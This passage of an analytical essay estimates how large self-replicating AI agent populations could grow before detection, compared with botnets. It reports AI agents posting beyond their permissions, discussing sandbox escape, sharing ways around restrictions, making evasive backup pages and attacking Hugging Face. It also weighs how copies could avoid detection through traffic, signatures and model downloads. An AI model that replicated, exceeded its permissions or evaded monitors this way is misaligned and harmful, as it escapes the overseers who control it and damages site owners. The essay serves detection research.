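The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator in which Palisade extended its results to an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulator, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That is one doubling every 53 minutes, slightly faster than Conficker's growth on its first day. Palisade calls the result an upper limit. In practice, the agents would need to find vulnerable servers with GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main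 bottleneck.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading when it runs out of machines with the flaws those attacks exploit. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*) built a worm that used an open-weight model to devise an attack for each machine it encountered. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices.

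The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. In some runs it reached seven generations, each launched by the one before. It also used published information about three flaws, which became public after the model's training ended, to gain full control of machines.

Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, and copies on the others sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers used a shared pool of GPUs for the main runs, which may have sped up the spread. In a separate test, the worm installed its own model on a machine with a real GPU in 22 of 32 attempts.

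This test also favoured the attacker. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or any other active defence. The researchers deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation, which seems right. Neither the Palisade experiment nor this one measured how quickly a defender would have noticed the copies, so neither provides an estimate of noise per machine.

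The simulator and the worm give very different growth rates. The simulator's population doubled every 53 minutes, while the worm spread at a roughly steady pace at first and then slowed, averaging about three new machines a day. Suppose each machine has a one in 100,000 chance per hour of exposing the whole population, the illustrative figure used earlier for botnets. At the simulator's rate, the median size at recognition would be about 55,000. At a steady three machines a day, it would be about 130, reached after six weeks. Both figures are extrapolations, since the simulator never ran out of targets and the worm had only 33. But the 400-fold difference shows that we can say little about size at recognition until we know how fast agents would spread outside a laboratory.

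### Thousands of agents on a German wiki

In one real case, outsiders recognised a large group of agents, although nothing suggests that those agents copied themselves. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September 2026) reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, starting in May, and had turned it into a message board. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) counted 18,000 messages over six weeks, signed with 3,700 different names. The number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

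Accounts differ on the agents' task. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI was probably testing their hacking abilities. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a test of web research, and Reuters reported that the researchers who found the activity also thought the agents had research questions to answer. The agents could read the web but were not supposed to post anything, yet they used the wiki to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

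The wiki's moderator noticed the posts almost at once but took them for spam. Business Today (2026) dates the first sighting to 2 June and says the moderator then spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. Nobody recognised the posts as agent activity until late August, about twelve weeks after the first sighting and more than a month after the posting had stopped, when a group including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for unauthorised agent activity.

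The researchers recognised the authors as AI agents from the speed of their edits and their focus on the sort of technical question AI companies use in tests. About half of the names suggested a connection with OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. These clues were unusually helpful, and agents with ordinary names that posted at human speed might still look like spammers.

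Once the first site was public, others turned up quickly. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours, he was sharing further sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports at least 12 more sites, while a group of volunteers told Axios that it had traced likely activity to at least 14. Most of the sites, which included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, had only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence was unconfirmed.

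OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks before the report, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 10 September the company had acknowledged only that site and was promising a framework for disclosing similar events. The case resembles Popa, whose traces were also public long before anyone outside connected them.

### Computing power and income

A bot in a proxy network needs almost no computing power, but an agent that runs its own model needs a powerful GPU. Air and colleagues put the rent for a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 a month. To cover this rent, a copy would have to earn at least 400 times the $1.80 a month estimated earlier for a machine in 911 S5. Renting GPUs for a thousand copies would cost roughly $9 million to $18 million a year.

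Earning that much means dealing with customers, banks or victims, any of whom might become suspicious. Agents that rent their computers should therefore be recognized at a smaller size than if they needed no income, and this is fairly certain if they live by fraud. If they sold useful work, such as programming, their customers might have as little reason to complain as the owner of a TV box that relays traffic.

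Agents could avoid the rent by stealing computing power, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. The owner might then notice that an expensive machine was busy when it should have been idle. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) puts the power draw of an H100, a common data-centre GPU, at about 1.28 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. Running one all day would use about 31 kilowatt-hours. That probably makes a hijacked GPU easier to notice than a hijacked TV box, but an organisation with hundreds of GPUs may not keep track of each one.

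The need for GPUs also limits how many machines agents can use, so a population might, like Slammer, run out of suitable targets before anyone recognised it. This limit would keep the population small but wouldn't make it easier to find.

Both effects are weaker if one model serves many machines. In Guan and colleagues' network, 28 of the 33 machines were meant to have no GPU, so an investigator could have found up to 33 infected machines but at most five models. Anyone setting a threshold for AI agents would have to specify whether it refers to models or infected machines.

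*Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates that ten V100s, an older type of GPU, would provide more than enough computing power for any of the harmful AI campaigns it modelled, and predicts that hardware requirements will fall. A group of agents could therefore do serious damage while remaining far smaller than most botnets.

### Traffic from copying and traffic afterwards

The larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it to another server within an hour requires an average of 264 megabits a second. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that moving so much data around a monitored company network would look suspicious.

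Suppose each new copy had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the rest. Under the model used for botnets, the median number of copies at recognition would then be at most about 700, however quickly the agents spread. Nobody has measured the real chance. It might be well above one in 1,000 in an office that monitors its network, and much lower in a data centre where people move AI models around every day.

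Air and colleagues make a similar point about legitimate traffic. They add that their agents transferred the model in several ways, and that some downloaded it from Hugging Face, a public archive, instead of copying it from the previous server. Such a download looks like the start of an ordinary AI project.

Once an agent has copied itself and its model to a new machine, the copy can keep working without any outside connection. It doesn't need to contact a command server, so defenders may have no domain to sinkhole, and it wouldn't produce the steady traffic that helped people count Conficker and Kimwolf. Copies without a GPU would still have to send requests to a machine that had one.

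Traffic would probably make the population recognizable at a smaller size while the agents were spreading through office networks, and only at a larger size once they had settled. The evidence is better for the first effect, because people can measure the size of the files the agents would copy. The second assumes that agents would exchange few messages, but the agents on the German wiki posted thousands.

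Even if a company noticed the copying, it might respond too slowly. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade experiment, but the researchers cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion.

### Whether copies share a signature

Mirai's bots shared a fingerprint, but Guan and colleagues' worm generated different attacks for different machines, so a detection rule that matched one attack could easily miss another. Palisade's copies also differed in how they arranged their files and started their programs.

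Every exact copy of a model has the same weights, so finding Qwen on a server doesn't show that an agent put it there. Thousands of people may have installed it for ordinary reasons. The prompt and harness would be much better evidence. In Palisade's chain, each copy passed on the original prompt, so anyone who captured one copy could have searched other servers for the same text. But an agent could reword its prompt more easily than Sality's operator could replace the key that every bot carried.

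Shared habits may be harder for agents to remove. One person with an AI agent used the names and phrases on the German wiki to find more sites in a few hours. But these clues helped only after someone had recognised the first site, as was also true of Mirai's fingerprint. A population without a fixed signature would therefore probably be larger when outsiders first recognised it, but the lack of a signature might make less difference to how quickly they found the rest. This conclusion warrants moderate confidence at best, because the agents on the wiki were apparently copies of the same company's models and did little to disguise their style.

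### Agents that change their behaviour

Botnet operators already react to defenders. Kimwolf's operators moved their bots to new domains after each takedown. AI agents could react without waiting for a person. On 19 June, when agents noticed that someone was deleting the wiki's pages in alphabetical order, they created backup pages with names beginning with "ZZZ". Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls, although the researchers had not told it to.

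*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which are better at evading detection would gradually replace the others. Noise per machine would then fall, and the population would be larger by the time it was recognized. But this requires many generations and copies that differ in ways they pass on. The worm averaged about five generations in a week, and a population found that early would have had little chance to evolve.

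Changing behaviour can also make an agent easier to detect. An agent that tries something new may fail, as 56% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine did, and each failure might leave a record on a network with working defences. If agents share what they learn, as the worm's copies did with passwords, finding one copy could also lead investigators to several others.

Current agents may therefore be easier to notice than a well-tested botnet, while more capable ones could be much harder to notice. This is the least certain part of the comparison. The wiki agents discussed ways to avoid detection, but there is no good evidence of how well a large group of agents could evade people who were looking for them.

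### What a model provider can see

Agents don't need their own GPUs if they use a model over the internet from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They would then only have to copy a prompt and a harness, so spreading would produce very little traffic. But every copy would send its requests to the same provider, which could compare them and cut them all off.

A provider would have all the agents' requests in one place, whereas the evidence about a botnet is usually split among many observers. No botnet in the record gave one outside company such a complete view. Kimwolf came closest, because its encrypted lookups went mainly to Google and Cloudflare. Agents that depend on a provider should therefore be recognized at a smaller size, perhaps a much smaller one.

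OpenAI's record in 2026 is a reason for caution. In July, its agents used another unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that sent its chief scientist to investigate. Business Today reports that about 1,200 agents created the board and 700 of them took part in the attack. Reuters reports that the plot went undetected for more than a week. OpenAI was running these agents itself, so it could see them more easily than it could see a customer's agents.

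Guan and colleagues point out that a company's refusals and usage limits cannot stop a worm that runs its own open-weight model. Removing the provider would fairly certainly raise the size at recognition compared with agents that depend on one. But the worm would also have to find GPUs and move very large files, which would create more activity that defenders could detect. Nobody has measured either effect outside a laboratory, so it is unclear which would be larger.

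A provider might also recognise a population and say nothing, as OpenAI apparently did for weeks after it learned about the German wiki. The published size could then be far larger than the size when the provider recognised the population.
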